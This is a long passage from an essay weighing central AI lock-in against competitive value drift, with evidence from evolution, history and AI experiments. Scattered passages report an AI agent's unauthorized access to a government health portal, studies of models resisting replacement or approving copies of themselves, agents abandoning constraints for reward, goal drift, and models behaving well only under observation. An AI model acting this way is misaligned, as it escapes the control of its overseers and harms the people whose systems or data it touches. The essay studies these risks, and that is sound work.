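Suppose companies use AI agents to answer customers, and most of the agents mention refunds that customers are owed but haven't asked for. Agents that don't mention them save the companies money, so companies run more and more of those agents. Nobody notices the change, because the companies measure only how fast agents close cases and how satisfied customers say they are, and a customer who never hears about a refund doesn't complain. So nobody acts, even if every director would object and could replace the agents tomorrow.

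A newspaper might publish the figures years later. By then customers may see unrequested refunds as old-fashioned, and the companies may have handed their purchasing to agents that choose only on cost. People could still reverse the change, but few might object to it. Or everyone might object, but any company that brought back the honest agents would lose money to its rivals, and there might be no regulator with authority over all the companies.

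To restore a lost value, people must notice the loss, want the value back, and have the power to restore it. The chance of recovery is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each is 80 per cent, an invented figure, the chance of recovery is only 51 per cent. In the earlier invented comparison, competition and limits were equally risky when people had a 70 per cent chance of recovering from drift. For recovery to be that likely, three equal chances would each have to be about 89 per cent. Competition can also lower all three at once, because the agents who still hold a value are the most likely to notice its decline and want it back, and they are the ones losing resources.

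Under a hated tyranny, people usually know what they have lost and want it back, but they lack the power to get it. Harsher rule may frighten them, but it also gives more of them a reason to want change. If the dictator dies or his AI forces fail, somebody is ready to use the opportunity. If drift had left people with no wish for their old values, they would let the same opportunity pass.

This contrast disappears if a ruler has shaped his subjects to approve of him, as MacAskill expects a dictator with advanced AI to do. The ruler's death might then change very little. The ruler would at least know what he had removed and could change his mind, whereas nobody plans drift, so nobody may have kept track of what was lost. But a ruler has a motive to destroy the evidence, as Akhenaten did with the names of other gods. Competitive drift involves no such motive, and old records might survive because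 nobody bothered to delete them.

### Can evolution go backwards?

Biologists have long argued about whether a species can recover what it has lost. In 1905 the Belgian biologist Louis Dollo declared that "An organism never returns to its former state" (quoted in The New York Times, 2009). Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* that Dollo's law in its original form allows a lost trait to reappear as long as it does not exactly match the ancestral one. Many biologists now treat any reappearance as an exception, and have reported many. The Eurasian lynx has a second lower molar that the ancestors of all cats had lost, and several groups of stick insects have regained wings. Most such claims depend on family trees reconstructed from living species. Forni and colleagues accept that errors in this method cast doubt on some claims,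 but others have held up under newer tests.

Lost traits often return because some other use has kept their machinery working. The lynx regained a lost tooth because it still needed the genes that build its other teeth. Birds have not regained teeth. Researchers can make chicken embryos start to grow them, perhaps because feathers and scales rely on some of the same genes. But these teeth lack enamel and dentine because the genes for both have decayed. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* proposes that a structure can reappear only if the body still fully develops a related one.

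The genes for a trait also decay faster when the trait is a disadvantage. In blind cavefish, selection has favoured mutations that disable the genes for eyes and pigment, which take energy to maintain. Genes for a useless but harmless trait decay more slowly, through random mutations that selection doesn't remove. Similarly, a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage might disappear faster than one they merely have no occasion to use.

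The biologists Henrique Teotónio and Michael Rose tested whether evolution could be reversed in fruit flies. *History matters* (Wells, 2000) describes how they selected flies for 100 generations or more, some to survive starvation and others to reproduce early, midway or late in life, and then returned the populations to the ancestral conditions for 50 generations. Some traits returned fully to their ancestral state. Others did not change significantly, or moved back quickly at first and then stalled. A shortage of genetic variation did not seem to explain the incomplete reversals, because hybrid populations followed similar patterns.

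In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation*, Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues (2009) tracked gene variants along one chromosome in flies during 50 generations of reverse evolution. The flies became as well adapted to the old conditions as their ancestors had been, although the frequencies of the variants returned only part of the way. There had been no general loss of variants, so selection could still act on the old ones.

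The flies had outside help that a drifting society might not have. The researchers knew the ancestral conditions, wanted to recreate them, and completely controlled how the flies lived. If they had left the flies under the new conditions, selection would not have pushed them back toward their ancestral traits.

### A protein that could not go back

Even strong selection may fail to reverse a change if later changes depend on it. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, studied a receptor, a protein that switches genes on when a hormone binds to it. An ancient version responded to several hormones, but its descendant 40 million years later responded only to the stress hormone cortisol. The team worked out the sequences of both ancient proteins from those of living animals and made the proteins in the laboratory.

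Thirty-seven of the protein's amino acids had changed over that period. Earlier experiments had shown that seven of these changes, two of them crucial, were enough to give the older receptor the newer one's preference for cortisol. The obvious way to restore the older receptor's function was to reverse those seven.

| Changes reversed in the newer receptor | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Responds only to cortisol |
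| The two crucial changes | Responds to no hormone |
| All seven changes | Responds to no hormone |
| Five later changes only | No improvement in the old function |
| The seven and the five together | Old function largely restored |

The five later changes had probably improved the new function slightly or made no difference to it, but they had also weakened parts of the protein that held its old shape together. Selection could hardly undo them, because it tends to preserve changes that help immediately, and reversing the five first brought no benefit. Reversing the seven first left a protein that did not work. Bridgham and colleagues put the probability of all the necessary changes occurring together at "virtually zero".

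*Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch* reports a similar obstacle in a mollusc's receptor, which regained its sensitivity to oestrogen only when researchers reversed four changes together. Bridgham and colleagues say that learning how common such obstacles are will take more research. They expect a change to be hard to reverse when it involves several parts that depend on one another, and easy when the parts act separately.

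A function can also return by a new route. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that acquired 26 mutations while researchers selected it for a new function. When they selected it for its original function again, it recovered that function after only five of those mutations reversed and nine new ones arose. Likewise, people may be able to restore a value without restoring the society that used to hold it.

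### Surviving variation and accumulated dependence

A lost trait or value is easier to restore when it survives somewhere. *Plasmodium falciparum*, a parasite that causes malaria, can become resistant to the drug chloroquine. *A pivot mutation impedes reverse evolution across an adaptive landscape* cites one resistant population that became sensitive to the drug again only after migrant parasites with the old genes replaced it. If competition eliminated a value in one country, people from elsewhere who still held it could similarly bring it back, but there would be no such people if competition eliminated it everywhere.

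Lost values become harder to restore as people come to depend on what replaced them. In the refund example, companies might cut their prices, expecting to keep unclaimed refunds, and investors might lend to them on the same assumption. Bringing back the honest agents would then mean raising prices or defaulting on debts, even if everyone preferred honesty.

The analogy with AI is limited because people can redesign AI agents on purpose. Bridgham and colleagues deliberately made the twelve reversals that selection could not. An AI developer could likewise change many features of an agent at once, even if some intermediate versions would be unprofitable. The developer might also have a stored copy of an earlier version.

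But the researchers first had to find out which changes were blocking the reversal. They did this partly by examining living receptors that still responded to the old hormones, which showed what the lost form had required. AI developers trying to restore a value might similarly need surviving examples to learn what it required. They would also have to want the value back, and biology offers little guidance on that because proteins have no preferences.

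### Why farmers did not go back

The spread of farming is a historical case of accumulated dependence. Early farming often yielded fewer calories for the effort than foraging did, according to *Spread of the cycles*. It became more productive relative to foraging as the population grew, because each additional forager on the same land found less food, whereas a new farmer could clear more land and harvest about as much as the last one. While the two were about equally productive, people could switch in either direction, and some groups did return to foraging.

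Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers (the numbers are invented). While only 90 people live there, they can give up farming whenever they like. Once there are 600, returning to foraging would force at least 500 of them to leave or starve. That can keep the villagers farming even if they dislike it and no ruler forbids them to go back.

Skeletons provide evidence that early farmers were less healthy than foragers. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Height reflects health because malnutrition and disease in childhood can stunt growth. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and settled villages that exposed people to more infections. In some regions,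 however, height stayed the same or rose, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* notes that foragers and farmers in many places did not differ so sharply in diet or infectious disease.

The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world. They also may not have noticed their health declining, since the decline was spread over many generations.

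People eventually recovered from some of the damage without returning to foraging. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons of foragers and farmers from Central and Southeast Europe. It describes impaired growth after farming began, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Someone who cared mainly about health could call this a slow success, but someone who valued the foraging life itself could not.

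However, farming is a practice rather than a value, so its spread is weaker evidence about the loss of values. Hungry farmers still wanted to be well fed, so each generation had a reason to look for improvements. If competition had removed that desire, nobody would have had that reason.

### How Chinese families gave up footbinding

People have sometimes escaped a harmful competition by agreeing to stop together. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet to keep them small, which crippled the girls. In a 1996 article on how the practice ended, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that competition for husbands kept families from stopping. Even parents who hated hurting their daughter would have damaged her chances of marriage if they had stopped alone.

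From the late nineteenth century, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons made the one about daughters safer to keep, because it meant there would be families for the daughters to marry into. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to zero by 1919.

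Campaigners had made people aware of an alternative by telling them that women in other countries did not bind their feet. Parents had never stopped wanting their daughters to be healthy, and the associations then made it possible for them to act on that wish. The associations could start locally because a family needed only enough other families for its children to marry into. Neighbours could also see whether a family kept its word, as the fishers of Alanya could with one another.

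Coordination may be only part of the reason footbinding ended. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that mothers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting still at work such as spinning, and that factory-made cloth destroyed the value of this labour. If they are right, footbinding ended partly because it was no longer profitable, and AI developers could not count on a similar change in incentives. Unbinding also could not fully repair the feet of women whose bones had already set.

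### Why nobody can recall released weights

Coordinating to reverse a change in AI systems would be even harder if the models' *weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training, had already been published. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can alter or withdraw the model for everyone, but once it publishes them, anyone who downloads the files has a complete working copy that does not need the company's servers.

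A company that has released a model's weights can later delete its download page, withdraw the licence and ask websites to take the files down. But it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. People may also have modified the model and passed it on under another name. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies people already had.

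A released model is practically impossible to recall, because an authority would have to search private computers everywhere. But the model will not necessarily keep spreading. A copy has little influence if nobody runs it, and running many copies of a large model takes expensive hardware that is easier to find than a file. Users may also switch to better models.

Decentralists can also see this as an advantage. If a ruler wanted to eliminate every model with certain values, published copies could preserve those values for anyone who later wanted them back. Someone would still need enough hardware to run the copies and a reason to prefer them to the models that had replaced them.

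### What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

Some incidents in 2026 show how long developers took to notice unwanted behaviour by their agents, and whether they could still stop it. These incidents were not cases of evolutionary drift, since nobody has shown that selection among competing agents caused the behaviour, and the developers still wanted their agents to behave differently.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The access began on 18 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after a separate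 incident in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access began.

The warning arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, informed the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. The government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

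With one round of copying a day, driven agents in the invented example described earlier would grow from 1 per cent to about 68 per cent of the population during an eight-week delay. The same delay might hardly matter in a population that changed more slowly.

Drift could be easier to find than a single break-in, because a change in most agents should show up in any reasonable sample of them. But an auditor would have to know which trait to measure. A break-in is a distinct event that investigators can recognize in the records, whereas drift may consist of many small changes that each seem harmless. The eight-week delay also comes from a case that OpenAI eventually found. Undiscovered cases have longer delays, which nobody can include in an average.

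The pauses of 2026 are more encouraging, because OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's later delay show that developers could still hold back work on their own systems. But both companies did so while they still wanted their systems to be safe. Neither could have stopped a rival's training or the use of a model whose weights were already public.

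## If AI values can be copied exactly, which side does that help?

A developer that has kept an old version of a model can load it again and question it. No human society can do this with its ancestors, so history is a poor guide to how long values might last in software. The two sides also seem to expect opposite things of AI values, since decentralists fear AI enforcers whose loyalties never change, while coordination advocates fear competing systems whose values change too easily. Both fears depend on how accurately AI systems can pass on their values.

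### Storing values without errors

Computers store information as discrete digits, so they can compare copies digit by digit and repair any that differ. *Digital error correction* adds redundant information to make this possible. In the simplest method, the computer keeps several copies of each digit, takes the digit that most copies share, and overwrites the rest to match, so errors don't build up. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong between checks. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about 3 in a million with three copies, 1 in 100 million with five, and 1 in 29 billion with seven.

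More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. Computers can also protect calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra computation per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long calculations remain practical.

Keeping extra copies works only if errors affect them independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so an institution would keep copies in many places and replace each one that failed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could then remove them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid.

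A stored AI system could also preserve values in more detail than a document could. People could ask it new questions, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about new technologies.

### Why an AI's goals might still shift

Error correction keeps a file intact and makes a program run correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that a correctly running program makes to itself. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning changes the system. If its goals were stored separately, it could learn without changing them. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can alter. If AI values are similar, Finnveden and colleagues say, nobody can be confident that new experience would never shift them.

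Goals also depend on concepts, and concepts can change. If AI systems start buying things, an agent told to treat customers fairly would have to decide whether those systems count as customers. Two exact copies of that agent might learn about this change in different ways and give different answers.

Some causes of change in human values may not apply to AIs. People's values shift with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because this flexibility helped their ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training forms goals could try to leave these tendencies out.

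### Checking successors against the original

MacAskill describes how a government could guard against drift in an AI system that enforces its constitution. The government would store the original system's weights and occasionally reload them to check whether later versions still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

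The reloaded system would know nothing about events since its creation, and learning enough about them to judge its successors might change it too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that a better-informed version has drifted. Its wishes may plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. The original, given a fair summary of the better-informed version's reasoning, may be confident that that version has broken a rule. Or copies may reach different verdicts when they hear the same arguments in a different order. An institution could run many copies, brief each one differently and compare their answers. A majority vote would cancel out random changes, but it would miss a change that the same information caused in every copy.

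The stored original must also be able to understand its successors. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies models trained with rewards for answers that a computer can check. When the tasks were new to them, the models' language drifted, and models that started out identical became harder for one another to read. The paper did not test stored originals, but they might also find their successors harder to read. A central authority could forbid this kind of training, but competing developers need it to make progress.

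Rival powers could also use stored originals. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build an AI system to enforce a treaty, then use the stored original to check its successors. Each country would need proof that all of the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty, which would require much better methods for reading a system's goals from its weights.

### Four cases

Anyone with a model file can already copy it exactly. It is harder to know whether working systems can keep their makers' values while they learn, and pass those values on to more capable successors. The table shows what might follow in each case.

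| | One authority | Many competing powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Values pass on exactly** | Enforcers stay loyal for as long as the authority lasts | No new values arise, but some existing ones gain power |
| **Values shift** | Enforcers may turn against the founders' aims or one another | New values keep arising, and competition favours some of them |

Under a single authority, exact copying removes one of the few ways an entrenched regime might still change. It would preserve good rules as faithfully as bad ones, including a rule that lets citizens vote the authority out. But if the founders left out such a rule, no later generation of enforcers would add it.

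If values shift, even an authority with no rivals will probably change eventually, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose its enforcers' values have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of changing enough to transform the regime, and one such change in ten leads to an acceptable society while the rest lead to another bad regime, perhaps replacing a human tyranny with an AI one. With these invented numbers, half of all such regimes would be gone after about 690 years. If each new bad regime changed at the same rate, half of these societies would have become acceptable after about 6,900 years.

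When many powers compete, exact copying prevents values from fading by accident, but it also preserves the values of whoever wins. If agents that care only about growth took over, their descendants would keep that goal and never regain other values, such as an interest in art. MacAskill sees a related danger in a world without a dictator, where people who can choose the next generation's values may repeat the moral views of their own time and so lose a source of moral progress.

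Coordination advocates have most reason to fear the combination of many powers and shifting values. New variants of values keep appearing, and a lost value might return by chance, but it would become less common again if it still put its holders at a disadvantage.

An archive of old models could help in all four cases if someone wanted to use it. The stored files stay the same even if working systems drift, so a society could reload them to learn what it used to value. A central authority could destroy the archives within its reach, but nobody in a competing population could destroy them all. Better copying therefore supports the decentralists' argument more than their opponents'. It removes a possible escape from central lock-in, slows one cause of competitive drift, and makes recovery from drift easier.

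### Would competition still change values?

Some writers expect values and competition to become independent of each other once AI systems can design successors that share their values perfectly. The second term of the Price equation, which measures change during copying or redesign, would then be zero. Competition could redistribute power among holders of existing values, but it could not create new values. If no value helped its holders win, the selection term would also be zero, and the distribution of values would stop changing except by chance.

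Exact copying alone does not stop driven agents from taking over. The driven agents described earlier copied themselves perfectly, and they took over because they multiplied 1.1 times as fast as the rest. Making them rarer at the start only delays the takeover. If one agent in a million were driven at the start, driven agents would be a majority by round 145, and if one in a billion were, by round 218. The population is safe only if it contains no driven agents, and anyone able to build AI systems could add one.

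Patient agents, which postpone what they enjoy, could keep up. But they would also have to check that their successors shared their values, while agents that didn't care about this could use each new design at once. Suppose the checks make careful agents grow 2 per cent more slowly per generation, another invented figure. Careful agents would then fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 460 generations. As indifference to successors' values spread, new values could arise. So even if values can be copied exactly, checking the copies must barely slow growth, unless careless agents fail often enough to lose their lead.

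Early evidence suggests that values can affect how well AI agents perform. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents given different statements of values. Agents told to value openness did better than those told to value conservation when both used Anthropic's Claude Opus or the cheaper Claude Sonnet, but not when they used the still cheaper Haiku. On one set of programming tasks, the spread between agents with different values shrank to about a third when they could rewrite those values as they worked. The agents may have moved towards whatever worked, as someone worried about drift would predict. But their values were short written statements, which are much easier to change than what a model has learned in training.

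### Stability over long tasks

Recent models can hold to a goal very steadily over a single long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told AI agents to maximize profits for an investment fund while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. They scored drift from 0, with all the money in the right shares, to 1, with all of it in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or close to zero. The newer models did better than the agents in *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift in which every agent drifted more in long runs under pressure.

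The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued its mistakes over the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A record of past behaviour can therefore spread drift to a successor that had not drifted, or keep an agent pursuing a goal that its operators have withdrawn. Both are reasons to restart systems from a clean copy. But the goals in these tests came from instructions that agents had to follow for 40 steps, so the tests don't show whether an AI would keep its own values for years.

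### Stability under further training

Further training can weaken values that developers have instilled, even when its subject is harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 more examples about chemistry. The models' values moved away from their developers' intentions, and direct requests for harmful help succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. So people who had kept the old training data could prevent most of the damage with little extra training.

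Not every study finds such damage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models generally kept their level of alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend) through further training on harmless tasks. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 retrained versions of one model and 92 of another with the originals. Changes in alignment were common, but their size and direction varied, and on copyright both models became safer on average. The amount of training also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained for 40 steps to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated questions, but models stopped after 8 steps had learned the task without this side effect.

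Developers may be able to make good values harder to remove. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier reward training. Because the comparison model had received no reward training of any kind, the researchers cannot tell whether the good traits made the difference or whether any heavy reward training entrenches behaviour. If the second explanation is right, a ruler could entrench obedience in the same way.

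### Stability across successors

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions, in 54 runs. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most runs, and one run kept this shared vocabulary through 101 versions. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core values, such as safety or helpfulness, dropped out of the text. These results describe the wording of the instructions more than the models' behaviour. In 20 comparisons of successive versions of GPT-4o's instructions, a judge could not reliably tell which version gave the better answer, so a value could probably leave the text without changing behaviour, or stay in it without having any effect.

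In other experiments, researchers train each model on its predecessor's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), they gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those numbers alone and repeated the step for ten generations, over which the trait slowly decayed. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) finds that repeatedly training models on their own output mostly does not strengthen their traits. Researchers still disagree about how traits pass through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a retraining method that needs little compute, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it even between models with different designs and training data.

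Change looks faster when systems improve themselves or when bad behaviour is rewarded. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and the losses accumulated. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that behaved well at first but abandoned their constraints when breaking them was rewarded, and other agents that copied this behaviour. *SEABench* (2026) criticizes earlier work on self-improving agents for not showing that self-improvement, rather than chance or another factor, caused the failures.

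Models may also learn to protect their own values without anyone intending it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its preferences. The statements expressed no wish to survive, but models that learned to identify with their preferences became 24 percentage points more likely to refuse to have them replaced. Those that identified with their weights approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 53 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent before training. Given control over a successor, models with such self-conceptions tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. These were choices in written scenarios, but they suggest that a developer could accidentally produce systems that resist correction.

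### From current models to long lineages

The contrast between GPT-4o-mini and its successors suggests that better models may stick to their goals more consistently. If that continues, the future will look more like the cases in which values are passed on exactly. But more capable systems may recognize tests and behave well only while people are watching. None of these experiments followed capable systems designing their own successors in a real market.

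Researchers also can't learn much about long lineages from short tests. Suppose they watched 100 handovers from one system to the next and saw no change in values. The risk of a change could still be as high as 3 per cent per handover, and at that rate a lineage would almost certainly lose a value within a few hundred handovers. Researchers would need to see about 28,000 independent handovers without a change to be 95 per cent confident that a lineage had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its values through 1,000 handovers.

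Returning to the original at each step could keep small changes from adding up. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar effect with knowledge. Agents passed on what they had learned about 56 simulated worlds in 300-character notes, and much of it disappeared over eight generations, mainly because each note summarized the one before. Writing each note from the full record instead recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss. An authority without rivals could take the time to check every successor against the original and run thousands of trials before trusting it, but a developer in a race probably could not.

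## Can one error turn into the other?

A policy meant to avoid central lock-in may lead to competitive value drift, or the reverse. One competitor can win and gain central control, and people and agencies inside a central authority still compete with each other. The earlier comparison of expected losses did not account for this because it treated the two outcomes as separate.

### How a competition can produce a permanent winner

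One competitor might get so far ahead that the others can no longer stop it. Whether a small lead can grow that large depends on how progress accelerates. Suppose two developers' systems each double in capability every year and one developer is three months ahead. The leader's system will stay about 19 per cent more capable than the other's.

Now suppose that better systems speed up research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader's system is twice as capable as its rival's after 21 months, and more than 16 times as capable shortly before 24 months. MacAskill expects AI research done by AI to follow something like this pattern, and argues in his Forethought essay that even a small lead could then become decisive. The pattern could not continue for long, because some limit, such as the supply of chips, would slow the leader down. The follower might then catch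 up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

A group could also win together, as in the imagined war over resources described earlier, which ends in a permanent alliance. Bostrom called this route to a singleton a "detour" and acknowledged that a doomsday weapon might kill everyone first. He doubted that the sides would divide neatly between agents who live richly and agents who only want growth. He also suggested that agents might prove their loyalty to an alliance by letting others scan their minds.

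Decentralists face a problem because avoiding a central authority today does not prevent one from forming later. The victors of a future conflict could set one up without asking anyone else to agree to its terms.

### Why AI might favour larger organizations

A winner might also emerge through ordinary business. Large companies spread their fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other. If one company makes all the steel and another makes all the railway carriages, each adds its own mark-up and some worthwhile sales never happen. A merged company could supply itself with steel at cost.

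Companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Employees have their own interests, so they hide information and managers have to check their work. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI workers who all shared the chief executive's aims would remove almost all of these costs, because they could ask each other questions and get honest answers. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. Some countries might realize this, nationalize everything, put it under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

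Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised several doubts in the comments on the post. He said that a large company's plans can be hard to communicate even when everyone wants the same thing, and that laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful. He also asked what makes an unproductive country disappear if nobody attacks it. Dai answered that such a country would survive but have less and less influence over the future. Dai also recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed like it might overtake theirs, and admitted that this was a warning about using theory to predict the future.

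The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) have since made a more formal version of the argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can own, and it lets the headquarters process far more data.

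They model a business such as a chain of *N* cafés, whose headquarters can handle information from only *K* of them. Central ownership produces more than local ownership if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by a factor λ, and α is the share of the ordinary return that a manager could get without the headquarters. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can follow ten cafés, λ must be above about 12 to guarantee that central ownership is better, but if it can follow all 100, λ need only be above about 1.2. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may sometimes be better even below them.

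Older computers have already had some of this effect. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1977 to 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, because local people may handle rare situations better, distant controllers may react too slowly, and competition law can block mergers.

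All this is better evidence for larger companies than for a single ruler. But competition law gives less protection in Dai's scenario, because the government that enforces it would own the monopoly. Shah likewise thought the greatest danger was a government that gained this power after its citizens had lost effective control of the government.

### Freezing whatever competition has produced

Defence dominance could protect a community's values from competitors, as discussed earlier, but it can also make the results of competition permanent. In the past it never lasted, because attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches. MacAskill suggests it might last in space, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to capture.

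The first group to acquire a star system could keep it indefinitely. If the rule were first come, first served, the groups with the most power when settlement began would get most of the stars. An auction would favour the richest groups, and even a carefully designed allocation would make its designers' mistakes permanent. Settlement could begin soon after AI transformed industry. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

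Defence dominance can prevent drift if it comes early, but if it comes late, it can lock in drift that has already happened. Suppose the agents in the invented population described earlier hold territory in proportion to their numbers. If conquest became impossible after 20 rounds of copying, driven agents would keep about 6 per cent of the territory. If it became impossible after 60 rounds, they would keep about 75 per cent.

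Values might change even if borders are secure. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would continue among several immortal powers with conflicting values. Under complete defence dominance, none could conquer another, but some might choose to create successors unlike themselves. MacAskill also accepts that owners might trade star systems or give them away.

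### How values can drift under a central authority

Offices in a central authority tend to go to people who are good at getting them. MacAskill expects that people who seek enough power to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Suppose that one official in 100 is ruthless, and that ruthless officials are twice as likely as others to win each promotion. Among officials promoted seven times, about 56 per cent would be ruthless. These numbers are invented, but a hierarchy can change the values of the people in charge in this way even if nobody in it changes their mind.

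If a ruler never aged, the contest for the highest office would end, but he would probably be someone the contest had favoured, and his values could then be permanent.

Departments under a central authority also compete. An authority that ran a whole economy would need to know which parts worked well. Dai suggested that each division of a giant company could keep its own accounts, so that the owner could close any that cost more than they were worth. Shah had assumed that each division would be the only one of its kind, so the owner would have no alternative to an inefficient one.

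The authority could solve that problem by setting up rival departments, but this would bring selection back. Suppose it funded each department according to how many violations its AI inspectors reported. Departments whose inspectors reported trivial violations would get more money and run more copies of those inspectors. Careful inspectors would become rarer, even though nobody had decided that care was unimportant.

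Bostrom wrote that a singleton formed by the victorious alliance could last only if it managed this danger. It would need a coordinated policy to stop internal developments from overturning its constitution, perhaps through the taxes and bans described earlier. With no outside rivals, it could at least slow down and correct its mistakes.

Distant colonies would be harder to control. Bostrom proposed giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. Checks on new generations would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would approach zero. Alternatively, the singleton could delay settling space until it had better methods of control. Both solutions reduce the risk of drift by making the singleton harder to escape.

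If a central authority collapsed, the world could be less able to handle competition than it was before the authority took over. Its powerful AI systems would still exist, and armed factions might fight over them. The national regulators and treaties it had replaced would not automatically return. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization can also discourage people from investing in their own skills, so fewer people might know how to run things locally.

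### A model with three states

A simple model with invented probabilities shows how these possibilities could combine over time. A *plural* world has many independent powers and still has the values people want to keep. In each decade it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming *centralized* and a 1 per cent chance of becoming *drifted*. A centralized world has a 10 per cent chance per decade of becoming plural again, but a drifted world never recovers.

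On average, a plural world becomes centralized ten times before it drifts. It recovers from centralization each time but never from drift, so every world eventually drifts. This takes 2,000 years on average.

If the odds are reversed, so that a drifted world has a 10 per cent chance per decade of recovering and a centralized world has none, every world ends up centralized in the long run.

| Time since the start | Plural | Centralized | Drifted |
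|---|---|---|---|
| *No exit from drift* | | | |
| 100 years | 51% | 43% | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| 10,000 years | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
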